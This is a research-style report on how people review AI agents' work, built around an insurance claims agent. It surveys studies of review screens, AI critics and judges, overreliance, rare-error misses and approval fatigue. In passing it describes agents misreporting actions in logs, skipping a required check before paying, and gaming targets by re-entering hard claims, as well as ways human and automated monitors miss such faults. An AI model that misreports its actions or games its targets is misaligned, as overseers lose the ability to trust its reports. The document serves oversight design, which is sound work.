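All the participants in the three studies worked for a large technology company and had used agents before. The tasks, such as comparing ticket prices, needed no professional training, so the studies don't show how experts would do when reviewing work in their own field. A claims handler might do better because she knows which steps to doubt, or she might trust a familiar-looking process even more.

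### Other interfaces that save time

Zhang and colleagues found much the same pattern with a different design. Their tool picks out the web pages an agent relied on and opens them live, with the agent's search terms and filters still in place and the relevant parts highlighted. Fourteen people from a university used it for four tasks, and for another four they used a screen with the agent's answer and ordinary source links. Both screens also offered the full list of the agent's steps.

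Participants reached correct answers in 130 seconds on average with the new tool and 168 with the ordinary screen. Their confidence was 6.05 out of 7 with the tool and 4.82 without it. But when the agent's answer was wrong, they submitted the correct answer in 19 of 28 cases with the tool and 17 of 28 without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

Recordings of the sessions suggest why review time fell much more clearly than errors did. People using ordinary links often repeated the agent's search in their own browser. They completed half of their correct reviews without leaving the new tool, compared with 5% on the ordinary screen. Some checked only that the agent had taken the expected actions, not whether those actions were right. The tool saved time by letting people skip an independent check, which is the step most likely to reveal a page the agent never visited.

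Two other studies found clear gains in both accuracy and speed, but on a different kind of question. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) describes a dashboard that shows a run as an activity feed, a timeline, a technical log and a view of the commands the agent ran. Eight people each answered 14 or 15 questions about a run in AgentGUI and as many about another run in an existing dashboard. With AgentGUI they took 90 seconds per question instead of 145 and got 93% right instead of 80%, although one low score on the older dashboard widened the accuracy gap. The questions covered facts such as how the agent had spent its time and which files it had produced. Finding such facts is useful to a reviewer, but nobody asked the participants whether the agent had done its job properly.

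In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) gave 20 people ten multiple-choice questions about coding agents' runs. Participants answered 95% of the questions correctly with a diagram of linked steps and 76% with the ordinary log, and took 44 seconds with the diagram and 100 with the log. Some questions asked where an error was or what had caused it, so participants knew there was an error, which a handler opening a claim doesn't know.

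The diagram also marks failed steps in red. In one example, one step failed because a search service limited requests, another because a command was too long, and a third because the agent called a tool it didn't have. The first failure did no harm, but the other two stopped the agent from saving its work. Software can detect failures like these because they produce error messages. At the claims desk, a payment made without an exclusion check produces no error message, only the result "$1,900 sent".

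A diagram also did well in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, a 2025 study of mathematical reasoning with 125 participants. People who could explore a model's solution as an interactive graph detected 85.6% of the errors, compared with 73.5% for those who read it as ordinary text. The flowchart came last at Microsoft, and one likely reason for the difference is that a mathematical solution contains everything a reader needs to check it, while a flowchart box labelled "look up policy" leaves out the policy the reader needs.

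People's opinions of flowcharts differ too. Wang, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *XAGEN*, had eight people at their own organisation try a tool for teams of agents, and the flowchart was its most popular feature. Participants had to repair the agents' instructions, and a chart with one box per agent is well suited to finding which agent to change. The study collected only ratings, but the researchers plan to measure how many faults people find and how quickly.

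### Showing the work in the profession's own form

The physicians who oversaw Google's consultation agent wanted a SOAP note because they already knew how to read one. A claims handler would similarly know how to read an ordinary claim file. If the date of the damage is missing, she sees an empty box where she expects a date, whereas the raw data that a tool returns may not show that anything is missing.

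hamel.dev's *What makes a good custom interface for reviewing LLM outputs?* (2025) gives the same advice from practice. It recommends displaying an email as an email and code as code, with the less important details folded away until the reviewer opens them. It also suggests keyboard shortcuts and a counter such as "Trace 45 of 100", but warns against adding features that aren't worth their upkeep. This is one practitioner's experience, and it comes without a test of whether reviewers find more errors.

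If the agent fills in the familiar form, the reviewer may assume the checks have been done, because a neatly completed claim file looks like the work of a colleague who has done them. The insurer should therefore fill the boxes directly from its own records and the customer's documents, and clearly mark any text the agent wrote.

Domain experts have had little say in most of these designs. Wang and colleagues interviewed 12 people before building their tool, but only two were domain experts with limited knowledge of AI. Their later participants complained that the agents' outputs still appeared as dense text.

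### Linking each claim to its source

If a summary states that the policy covers water damage, the handler should be able to click on that sentence and see the policy record from step 2. The link has to lead to the tool's result, because the agent's reasoning text would only restate the claim. In interviews by Yan and colleagues, experienced users of coding agents questioned summaries written by the agent and preferred to see its actions and their results.

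A link can also lead to the right page in the wrong state. If the agent sorted apartments by price and the link opens the unsorted list, the reviewer has to sort it again before she can check the agent's work. The tool by Zhang and colleagues avoids this by repeating the agent's clicks on the live page. In insurance, though, the policy on the live page may have changed since the agent read it, so the handler needs a stored copy of what the agent saw, and perhaps the current version beside it.

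A person or a program has to choose which sources the review screen shows. Zhang and colleagues used a language model, which selected 86% of the pages that people had marked as evidence. Of all the pages it selected, 80% were ones that people had marked. A reviewer who looked only at its selection would miss about one in seven relevant pages and have no sign that they were missing.

Reviewers may not check more when a screen gives them more links. In the second Microsoft study, some participants didn't open all the screenshots when several supported the same claim. In the third, nine of the 12 participants checked parts where a right answer was easy to recognise, such as arithmetic, and could still miss an error elsewhere. For example, a claims handler could confirm that $2,400 minus $500 is $1,900 and feel that she had verified the payment.

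### Assumptions, gaps and contradictions

A list of steps shows what the agent did, but the reviewer also needs to know what the agent assumed and what it looked for without success. The agent made the aquarium errors by guessing a price and a place of residence. When the Microsoft researchers added a list of assumptions, half of the participants in the second study praised it and two used it to find errors.

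A short list of assumptions is ambiguous, though. In the third study, two participants worried that an output with few or no listed assumptions probably had some that nobody had identified. A screen could reduce this problem by listing the facts the decision depends on and the source of each, with entries such as "Date of damage: no source" where a source is missing.

The same approach shows when an answer has no evidence behind it. In one run that Zhang and colleagues examined, the agent had to find the wheelchair-accessible bar nearest to a museum in Philadelphia. It wrote that it was answering from "domain knowledge," and it didn't base its answer on any page it had visited. The answer might have been right, but a user who saw no evidence pages in the display would know to check it.

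Participants in the second study also wanted to know when the agent had failed to find something, so the researchers separated "unknown" from "contradicted". The two call for different actions from the reviewer. Suppose a policy excludes burst pipes in unoccupied homes. If nothing in the file shows whether anyone was living there, the handler asks the customer. If the file contains a neighbour's statement that the house had been empty since November, she stops the payment. A single red mark for "not confirmed" would look the same in both cases. The researchers didn't test this distinction separately from the rest of the screen, so the only argument for it is that it makes sense.

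The requirements should come from the insurer's procedure. If the agent writes the checklist from its own plan and the plan omits the exclusions, the checklist will omit them too, and the handler will see every item ticked.

### What changed in the records

The one failed pizza order in the first Microsoft study shows why a reviewer needs more than the agent's log. The participant had added garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two.

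A review screen can show the affected records before and after the run. For the pizza, it would show an empty cart and then a cart with two items. For a claim, it would show the payments, the claim's status and any messages sent. The insurer's own systems should supply this information, because an agent that misreports an action in its log may also misreport it in a summary.

This display would also help expose an agent that re-enters difficult claims as new ones to meet its targets. Each action may look routine in a long list, but a reviewer would more easily question a closed claim and a new claim shown side by side for the same customer on the same day. None of these studies tested a before-and-after display on its own, so the cart example illustrates why one is needed but not how much it would help.

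### Finding the way through a long run

Participants at Microsoft wanted an overview from which they could open the details, and several tools offer this in layers. *DiLLS* (2026), a tool for diagnosing multi-agent systems, shows a summary of activities, a summary of the actions within each activity, and the details of each operation, with a filter to narrow the list. The top layer lets a reader skip most of a long run, but a summary written by a model can also hide a fault. The summary should help the reader reach the steps rather than replace them.

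Participants made little use of the short cited summary on Microsoft's final screen, but all 12 consulted the text record at some point. In the second study, where the record was separate from the summaries, only half consulted it. Connecting the checklist to the record probably made the record easier to use, though six participants said the connected design took effort to learn.

People read evidence in different ways. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, eight of the 14 participants used only a grid that showed all the evidence pages at once, while three relied mainly on a view that showed them one by one in order. A review screen can easily offer both.

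Desmond and colleagues describe an IBM viewer that divides each turn into thought, action and observation and gives each a distinct appearance. This makes it harder to confuse what the agent intended with what happened. A second mode shows the raw record, which reviewers occasionally need because formatting software can drop or misplace part of a run. The paper reports no test with users.

A loop can be hard to spot in a list, where it looks like a series of ordinary steps. *AgentDiagnose* (Ou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) instead draws a run as a timeline in which each coloured block is a web page and each dot is an action on that page. In one failed run, the blocks alternate between a login page and a search page, so a reader can see at once that the agent was stuck. The toolkit also displays word clouds of the agents' reasoning, a map of their actions and automatic scores. Ou and colleagues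 compared the scores with human ratings but didn't test whether any of the displays helps reviewers.

### Where the reviewer enters a label

If the labels are on a separate form, the handler has to remember or copy the number of the step she is judging. IBM's viewer avoids this by letting users mark individual thoughts and actions as positive or negative. Wang and colleagues attach a comment panel to each part of their flowchart. Participants rated that panel the least useful of the three features they tried, partly because 20-minute sessions left them too little time to use their comments.

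Marking single steps works when the agent got an action wrong, but not for the exclusion check it skipped. The handler could mark the payment as negative, but a colleague might think the amount was wrong. If she can label lines of the checklist instead, she can record the omission on the line "exclusions checked before payment".

The form also needs an option for reviewers to say that the record doesn't contain enough information. Participants in Microsoft's second study had this option, but the third study required a yes or no. Forcing a choice makes accuracy easier to calculate, but in a claims office it would record a handler's doubt as a pass or a fail, and nobody could later tell it from a firm decision.

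### A screen for the claims agent

For the burst pipe claim, the top of the handler's screen could show the claim in the insurer's usual format, the invoice as the customer sent it, and the message as the customer would read it. The payment system's own record would appear beside them, showing the change from no payment to $1,900.

Below that would come the requirements from the written procedure:

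| Requirement | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The policy covers the cause of damage | Met | Step 2, policy record |
| The policy was active when the damage happened | Unknown | Step 2 shows an active policy; no step gives the date of the damage |
| The agent checked the exclusions before payment | Contradicted | Payment at step 4; no earlier step opened the exclusions |
| No exclusion applies | Unknown | No step opened the exclusions |
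| The payment equals the invoice minus the deductible | Met | Steps 1 to 4: $2,400 − $500 = $1,900 |

A program can fill in the third and fifth rows from the log and the amounts. For a row that needs judgement, the screen could leave the status blank, rather than show a green tick, until the handler has opened the source. That should make her less likely to accept the agent's account, but the insurer would have to test whether it does.

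The third and fourth rows look similar but lead to separate verdicts. The handler can record straight away that the agent broke the procedure, but she has to open the exclusions and find out when the pipe burst before she can tell whether the customer was owed the money. At the bottom of the screen, she would therefore enter separate labels for the agent's conduct and the outcome, each with "can't tell" as an option.

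The screen would list the five steps in order down the side, with the tool calls and results visible and the agent's reasoning collapsed. She could open the reasoning to see why the agent went straight to payment, but she wouldn't have to read the agent's persuasive account before looking at the evidence.

This claim has only five steps, so she could read all of them in a minute. For a run of 100 steps, the screen would group the steps by stage, such as identifying the customer, checking the cover and paying. It would also list every record the agent had opened, including those it never used. The list might be ten lines long, so a medical file would stand out even if the agent had opened it at step 60 and never mentioned it again.

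## Machine help for the reviewer: flags, critiques and suggested verdicts

Before a claims handler reads a run, the insurer could have a language model read it and give her its findings. This help can take four forms, which differ in how much of the decision they leave to her.

| Kind of help | On the burst pipe claim | What it promises | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved evidence | The policy record, and a note that no step opened the exclusions | Less searching | She assumes the selection is complete |
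| A flag on a step | A mark on step 4, the payment | Her attention goes to the likeliest fault | She skims the steps that have no mark |
| A written critique | "The agent paid before it opened the exclusions" | A specific objection she can check | She accepts a false objection, or stops looking at the end of the list |
| A proposed verdict | "Fail: required check missing" | The quickest decision | She agrees without forming a view of her own |

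Overreliance means accepting the machine's output when it is wrong. One cause is **anchoring**, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Average accuracy can hide overreliance, because help that is usually right can raise the average while making people worse on the cases it gets wrong. To detect it, researchers have to compare people with and without the help on those cases alone.

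### Google DeepMind's comparison

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) made that comparison for several kinds of help in *Human-AI Complementarity*. The task was to decide whether a sentence written by Google's Gemini model was factually accurate. The researchers used 1,918 sentences with trusted labels. Their AI rater searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about it and gave a rating. They ran the rater 50 times on each sentence and took the most common rating as its answer. They measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that gave that rating.

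The AI rated 87.7% of the sentences correctly, and the majority vote of paid online raters was correct for 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right for only 60.5% and the majority vote for 71.3%. Using the majority vote for those sentences and the AI's rating for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then tested nine forms of help against no help, with about 72 different people in each group. These are individual raters' results on the 280 difficult sentences:

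| What the raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and judgements | 86% | Significantly lower than with no help |
| All of these and a confidence score | 84% | Significantly lower than with no help |

Evidence alone was the only form that clearly raised overall accuracy, from a reported 69.3% to 73.3%. The unaided figures in the table imply a starting point nearer 67%, so the exact gain is uncertain. The fuller displays helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong, so they produced no clear gain on average. Evidence may be safer partly because a quoted page, such as the policy record in the claims handler's case, can be accurate even when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

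In a further experiment, the majority vote of raters who had the evidence raised the combined accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%. Some of this gain may come from practice, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again. In a later round, unaided raters had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set. Evidence no longer helped raters significantly, and the full display with judgements and confidence made raters less accurate than those without help.

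That later round suggests that help designed for trainees could make experienced reviewers worse, and that organisations that employ experts should repeat their tests as their reviewers improve. The result may not carry over to claims handlers, because the raters had become practised at checking facts but were not specialists in any field.

### Flags, and steps without one

A flag directs a reviewer to a possible problem, but reviewers also draw conclusions when there is no flag. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, and in another two it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment that identified the problem. In the remaining two, the code had a defect that the checks did not catch. The instructions warned that the checks covered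 only basic functions.

Participants easily handled the visible failures but resolved only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). For 34 of the 43 defects they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. The seven advanced programmers did better than the others but still missed about four in ten silent defects.

A visible failure may have made people more careful for a short time. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects when the task came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This is weak evidence that the effect fades, because the second figure comes from six people and the tasks varied in difficulty.

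The claims desk could have the same trouble with step flags. If the judge flags an undated invoice at step 1, the handler might phone the customer, get the date and pass the run without noticing that nobody checked the exclusions. The screen could list what the judge looked for, so that the handler knows what she still has to check. A general warning that the judge can miss things probably won't be enough, since the programmers had the same trouble despite one.

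### CriticGPT and written critiques

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to write critiques pointing out errors in code written by ChatGPT. They paid contractors to put subtle bugs into the code and describe each one, so they knew in advance what there was to find. CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than other contractors did, although those contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code.

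Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft wrote more complete critiques than contractors working alone, and they included fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT did by itself. But their critiques were no more complete than CriticGPT's own. They often kept or deleted its comments and less often added new ones, so they mainly improved precision, by removing false objections, and did little for recall. A handler who reviewed a judge's list of objections the same way would remove the bad ones but might not find the skipped exclusion check if the judge had missed it.

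The team also ran CriticGPT on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a human reviewer had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, contractors who read its critique found a substantial fault in 24% of cases. When second reviewers rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they lowered the rating by a similar amount only 6% of the time. This suggests that a critic can help an organisation choose which answers to review again, though with many false alarms. The gap doesn't measure how much a critique helps someone review a given answer, because the contractors read critiques and also saw only answers that CriticGPT had flagged.

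CriticGPT is now outdated, and McAleese and colleagues said at the time that the short pieces of code it reviewed did not represent the work of future agents. They had not studied complex errors spread over many lines, which are closer to the faults in a long trajectory.

Later results give less reason to rely on written arguments. In the DeepMind study, reasoning shown with a judgement misled people when the judgement was wrong. Jain and colleagues also tried a form of debate, in which raters saw two full AI arguments for opposite conclusions. This avoided the overreliance but didn't help when the AI was right, and the raters may have ignored the arguments.

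### Two studies of suggested verdicts

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), a controlled study presented at the Association for Computational Linguistics, found that suggested answers had a strong effect. In the study, 410 online workers labelled excerpts from community conversations in New York and Boston. For the New York excerpts, they chose from 20 labels, including one for speakers who mentioned family and friends as a reason to get vaccinated. Five people labelled each excerpt. Some workers saw no suggestions, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama, either as text or already highlighted on the form.

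The suggestions didn't save time. On the New York excerpts, people took 54 seconds per excerpt without help and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's suggestions. An extra question about the suggestions' quality may explain the increase. In most comparisons, people with suggestions were more confident in their answers.

The annotators also adopted most of the labels that GPT-4 suggested. Without seeing the suggestions, a majority of annotators chose only about 40% of those labels. When they could see them, the figure rose to between 81% and 87%, and telling them that the suggestions came from an AI made little difference. The number of excerpts labeled as being about people who based their vaccine decisions on data rose from 4 to 19, which would have changed an analyst's conclusion about what motivated the community.

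These labels are subjective, and unaided annotators often disagreed, so nobody can say their labels were correct. Some suggestions may have reminded people of a label they had overlooked. The workers were also not experts, and an expert such as a claims handler may be more willing to reject a bad suggestion.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of court files, had a better result. A court can grant a default judgment when somebody sued over a debt doesn't respond, but it first has to check that the creditor's papers meet the legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues audited 188 such judgments in Los Angeles and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented them. They then gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training and randomly assigned them to review cases with or without an AI assistant. For each requirement, the assistant proposed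 "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with an explanation linked to quotations from the file.

Averaged across requirements, students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 25.9% faster. Much of the accuracy gain came from rejecting fewer sound cases. The published rates imply that the assisted students also caught 75 of 89 defects, compared with 67 for the unaided students. Six of the eight extra defects were violations of one requirement, that the amount requested must match the original complaint.

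Students with the assistant accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right, but they caught most of its mistakes. The time limit may have favoured the faster group, because after ten minutes the system marked any unanswered requirement as satisfied. Court staff would have more experience than the students but only about four minutes per case.

The two studies' results probably differ because the answers to the court questions were in the file. A student could click on the quoted date of last payment and confirm it faster than she could find it in about 55 pages. A reviewer can't check in this way whether a speaker's remark counts as "trust". The court assistant was also right between 87% and 98% of the time, depending on the requirement, so students were usually right to follow it. The students with help were only slightly more accurate than the assistant alone,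 and that difference could be due to chance. The physicians who edited g-AMIE's drafts also had little room to improve the diagnoses, which were mostly right.

By that reasoning, the insurer could safely propose a verdict on whether the policy covers water damage, with a link to the clause. Proposing a verdict on whether the message to the customer was clear would be riskier. The risk for omissions is somewhere in between. If the judge wrongly reports that the agent made every required check, there is no quotation to click on, so the handler has to look for the missing step herself.

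### Few tests on agent trajectories

Few experiments have tested machine help for people reviewing agent trajectories. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested something similar, a checklist added to an agent's record. It made people more confident in wrong answers without clearly improving accuracy.

The closest 2026 test of suggested verdicts is *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026). Its 1,886 questions include 106 from SHADE-Arena, a benchmark for detecting sabotage by agents. GPT-5-mini and more than 420 online participants without special expertise answered the questions. On the SHADE-Arena test questions, the model was right 57.8% of the time and the participants' majority answer was right 42.2% of the time.

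People got help only on the questions where the model was least confident. In one version, they saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Across all kinds of question, their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller rise could be due to chance. People also tended to stay with the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

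In another version, the model split each question into smaller ones and passed along the ones it was unsure about. This did not improve results on any of the three deception datasets. In one type of failure, the model produced questions about the subject of a conversation, such as gardening, but none about whether the AI in it was behaving suspiciously. A claims judge could similarly send a handler requests to confirm the deductible, the date and the spelling of a name, but none to check whether the agent had skipped a step.

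The study provides very little evidence about expert review of trajectories. No experts took part, and because the researchers took the least confident tenth of most datasets, the assisted questions included only about 11 from SHADE-Arena.

### Making the reviewer think first

Some designs deliberately slow people down before they accept a machine's answer. These **cognitive forcing functions** come from fields such as medicine and aviation. A doctor, for example, may have to name an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) compared three such designs with two ordinary displays of AI explanations and with no AI help, and concluded that forcing functions can reduce overreliance on AI.

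In one such design, the reviewer gives **a first verdict before she sees the machine's**. Suppose 50 of the insurer's 1,000 monthly claims are bad. A handler working alone would catch 30 of them, and the judge would catch 40. If their misses are unrelated, the handler would catch 6 of the 10 that the judge missed, so together they could find 46. If she reads the judge's verdicts first and follows them, they find 40.

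The extra six require a full reading of every claim, which takes 250 hours a month. The insurer would probably use this method only for large payments and a random sample. It should also store both verdicts, because a handler may drop a correct objection once she sees that the judge passed the run.

**Evidence without a verdict** takes less time, since the reviewer reads the run only once. The DeepMind study is the best support for this approach, though the benefit disappeared as raters gained practice. The reviewer can also be misled if the evidence is badly selected. If the model retrieves the policy's main page but not the page of exclusions, she may decide correctly on the evidence in front of her and still be wrong about the claim.

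**Hiding the confidence score** did not prevent overreliance on the full display in the study by Jain and colleagues. When raters saw only the overall judgement, they were less accurate on the AI's mistakes than without help. The difference was not significant, but the result is too close to call such a display safe. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the model's confidence on the deception questions was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, so hiding it there would not deprive reviewers of useful information.

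An organisation can also reveal the judge's verdict by accident. If handlers know that a pile contains only flagged claims, they know what the judge concluded about each one. The insurer could mix 100 flagged claims with 100 unflagged ones without telling the handlers which are which. The 100 extra claims would take 25 hours to read, but the handlers would also learn something about what the judge misses.

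There is less evidence for **requiring a reason**. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) includes, among the forcing methods, having people state why they accept or reject a suggestion. It also cites earlier work in which people relied less on wrong suggestions when they had to consider why the AI might be mistaken. Separate tests of requiring a reason for agreement are hard to find.

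The details of the form probably matter. If it asks for a reason only when the handler disagrees with the judge, agreeing is less work. If it accepts any text, she can paste in the judge's explanation. It might be better to ask "At which step did the agent check the exclusions?", because she can't answer that for the burst pipe claim without discovering that the agent never checked them.

People tend to dislike these methods. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions*, the designs that reduced overreliance most were often the ones people found frustrating, complex or cumbersome, and too much friction can make their work worse. A handler who resents having to give a first verdict can enter "pass" every time and wait for the judge's answer. The insurer could look for first verdicts entered within seconds of opening a run, but it would do better to require them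 on few enough claims that handlers take them seriously.

### Why assisted labels cannot validate a judge

Schroeder and colleagues also measured how good the models appeared to be. They treated the annotators' majority vote as the right answer and used the F1 score to measure how well GPT-4's labels matched it. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. GPT-4's labels were the same in both cases, so the whole increase came from the change in the human labels.

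A simple calculation shows how this happens. Suppose that unaided handlers would agree with the judge on a share *a* of runs. When they see its verdict, they switch to it in a share *s* of the runs where they would have disagreed. Then:

measured agreement = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *s*

If *a* is 70% and *s* is 50%, measured agreement is 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.50, or 85%, even though the judge is no better than before. The insurer can't work back from 85% to 70% unless it knows how often its handlers switch, and to find that out it needs some labels from handlers who haven't seen the verdict.

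Adding reviewers doesn't solve the problem if they all see the same suggestion. In the New York experiment, the overlap between GPT-4's suggestions and the labels all five annotators agreed on rose from 8% without help to as much as 38% with it. An organisation that took such agreement as a sign of reliable labels would be measuring the model's influence on its reviewers.

Assisted labels still have some use. If a handler has seen the judge's verdict and rejects it with a good reason, the insurer has probably found a mistake by the judge. The insurer learns much less if she agrees. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) warns that tired assessors tend to start agreeing with a model, and recommends comparing model labels that people checked with labels people made entirely by hand. Tallam's article in the Hindustan Times advises buyers of AI systems to ask whether reviewers judged the raw responses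 independently or started from a model's suggestions.

The best labels for checking a judge may therefore come from a different process than the best decisions about single claims. The law students decided more accurately with the assistant, but Worledge and colleagues measured their accuracy against labels from research assistants who had reviewed each case independently. The insurer could let its handlers use the judge on ordinary claims and have them label a random sample without it each month. If the system locks a handler's first verdict before showing her the judge's, the insurer can test the judge against her first verdict and base the payment on her final one.

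## Why reviewers miss errors, and how to test a review process

A claims handler will approve some bad runs even when the interface is clear and doesn't suggest a verdict. Problems are rare, she has many runs to review and little time, she gets tired, and rejecting a run is usually more trouble than approving it.

### Rare problems are easy to miss

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searched cluttered pictures for a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to a summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025).

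Professional searchers also miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, tested security officers on five sets of X-rayed bags. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, weapons were rare in every set except the fourth, where the officers were better at spotting them, and the improvement carried over into the fifth.

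The closest test to real review work is *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013). Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary screening work of 14 radiologists. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising an inserted case. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers in their daily work and 12% in the session. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in daily work were found by all six radiologists in the session.

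*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 results from 29 publications and found that people demanded much more evidence before calling a case bad when bad cases were rare. Their ability to tell bad cases from good ones did not change consistently. Professionals did not differ significantly from novices. Smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts in the evidence people demanded, so the average shift may be too high.

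A change in the radiologists' threshold for flagging cases probably doesn't explain the whole difference between their two results. They wrongly flagged 20% of the healthy cases at work and 27% in the session. Under the standard model, a threshold change that produced those extra false alarms would have cut missed cancers from 30% to about 23%, but they fell to 12%. This calculation is rough because there were only 50 healthy cases, but something else about the session may also have helped, such as the absence of clinic interruptions.

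Each kind of problem is also rarer than problems as a whole. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a phone game about baggage screening, in which players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If 2% of the insurer's runs are bad, most of those may involve skipped checks, and a handler might see only one run a year in which an agent reopens old claims as new ones.

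### From pictures to trajectories

All this evidence comes from studies of people searching pictures, and reading a trajectory differs in ways that could weaken or even reverse the effect. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every picture whether they had been right. A claims handler seldom learns whether she was right, so laboratory figures may overstate the effect on her.

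In some tasks where people classify borderline cases without feedback, rarity has the opposite effect, and they begin to count milder cases as bad. As the agent's messages to customers improve, a handler might start to fail messages that she would have passed a month earlier. But looking for a skipped exclusion check is more like a search, so she may stop looking after 200 runs in which the agent made the check.

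Task difficulty probably matters too. Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues (2013), in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, found no increase in misses for rare targets, even among novices, and suggest that their task may have been too easy. A review screen that makes missing steps obvious could therefore help reviewers catch them even when they are rare, though this would need testing.

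Until then, catch rates from interface experiments are poor forecasts of catch rates in real use. Half of the outputs in Microsoft's third study were wrong, and the same people might well catch a smaller share of the errors in a claims office where 2% of runs are wrong. The comparison between the study's two screens is safer, since rarer errors would probably affect catch rates on both.

### Time, and the cost of rejecting a run

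A careful review of a month's claims takes 250 hours. If the insurer gives one handler 125 hours for the job, she has seven and a half minutes per claim instead of 15 and has to skip some checks. She is likely to skip the ones that have seldom revealed a problem, so time pressure can make the effect of rarity worse.

A handler will also demand more evidence of an error before rejecting a run if rejecting it makes trouble for her. Suppose a second look costs the insurer $30 of a colleague's time. For a payment of $1,900, the second look is worthwhile whenever the chance that the customer is owed nothing exceeds about 1.6% (30 ÷ 1,900). But a referral may take the handler 20 minutes, count against her daily target and annoy her manager, while a wrong payment will probably never come to light. She therefore has good reason not to refer a payment until she is fairly sure it is wrong.

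Dan Leiva, who advises companies on AI, makes the same point in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, arguing that nobody will stop a process if they face a penalty for it. This is a consultant's opinion rather than a finding, but it fits the difference between the handler's costs and the insurer's.

### Approval fatigue and the 97% figure

Anthropic has published figures on Claude Code users' **approval fatigue**, the lapse of attention that Mitchell and colleagues warned about. The figures cover approval of single actions, not review of finished runs, but they show how hard it is to judge a reviewer from her approvals.

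Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users accepted 93% of permission requests. In August 2026, it reported a rate of 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* and took this as a sign that many users were approving requests by reflex.

The approval rate alone doesn't show whether users catch dangerous requests. Suppose 5 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. One user rejects all five, plus 25 others because she prefers a different approach. Another approves all five and rejects 30 harmless ones. Both have approved 97% of requests. Anthropic acknowledges that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, which suggests they push back when there is more to think about.

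Anthropic therefore ran a direct test, having a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

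This is much better evidence of careless approval than the 97%, but it may exaggerate the problem. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and 5% figures come from different people. Those who got through 50 requests may have been clicking quickly from the start. Anthropic was also arguing for its own product, an automated check that replaces most of these requests.

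That check blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. A second check by an inattentive person adds little, though a careful person may do better. Anthropic conceded in its earlier article that replacing somebody who examines every action with an automated check is "arguably a regression". At that time, the check missed 17% of 52 real cases where the agent went further than the user wanted.

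### Stated controls and operating controls

An article on AI governance published by Mondaq separates a **stated control**, which is what a policy promises, from the **operating control**, which is the mechanism that carries it out, and from the evidence that it operated. Auditors have long made similar distinctions. At the insurer, the three might look like this:

| | At the claims desk | How it can fall short |
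|---|---|---|
| Stated control | "A handler reviews every payment above $1,000" | Nobody has set aside time for the reviews |
| Operating control | The payment system holds the money until a trained handler releases it | The system releases the money automatically after 24 hours |
| Evidence | A record of what she opened, what she decided and why | The record contains only her name and a time |

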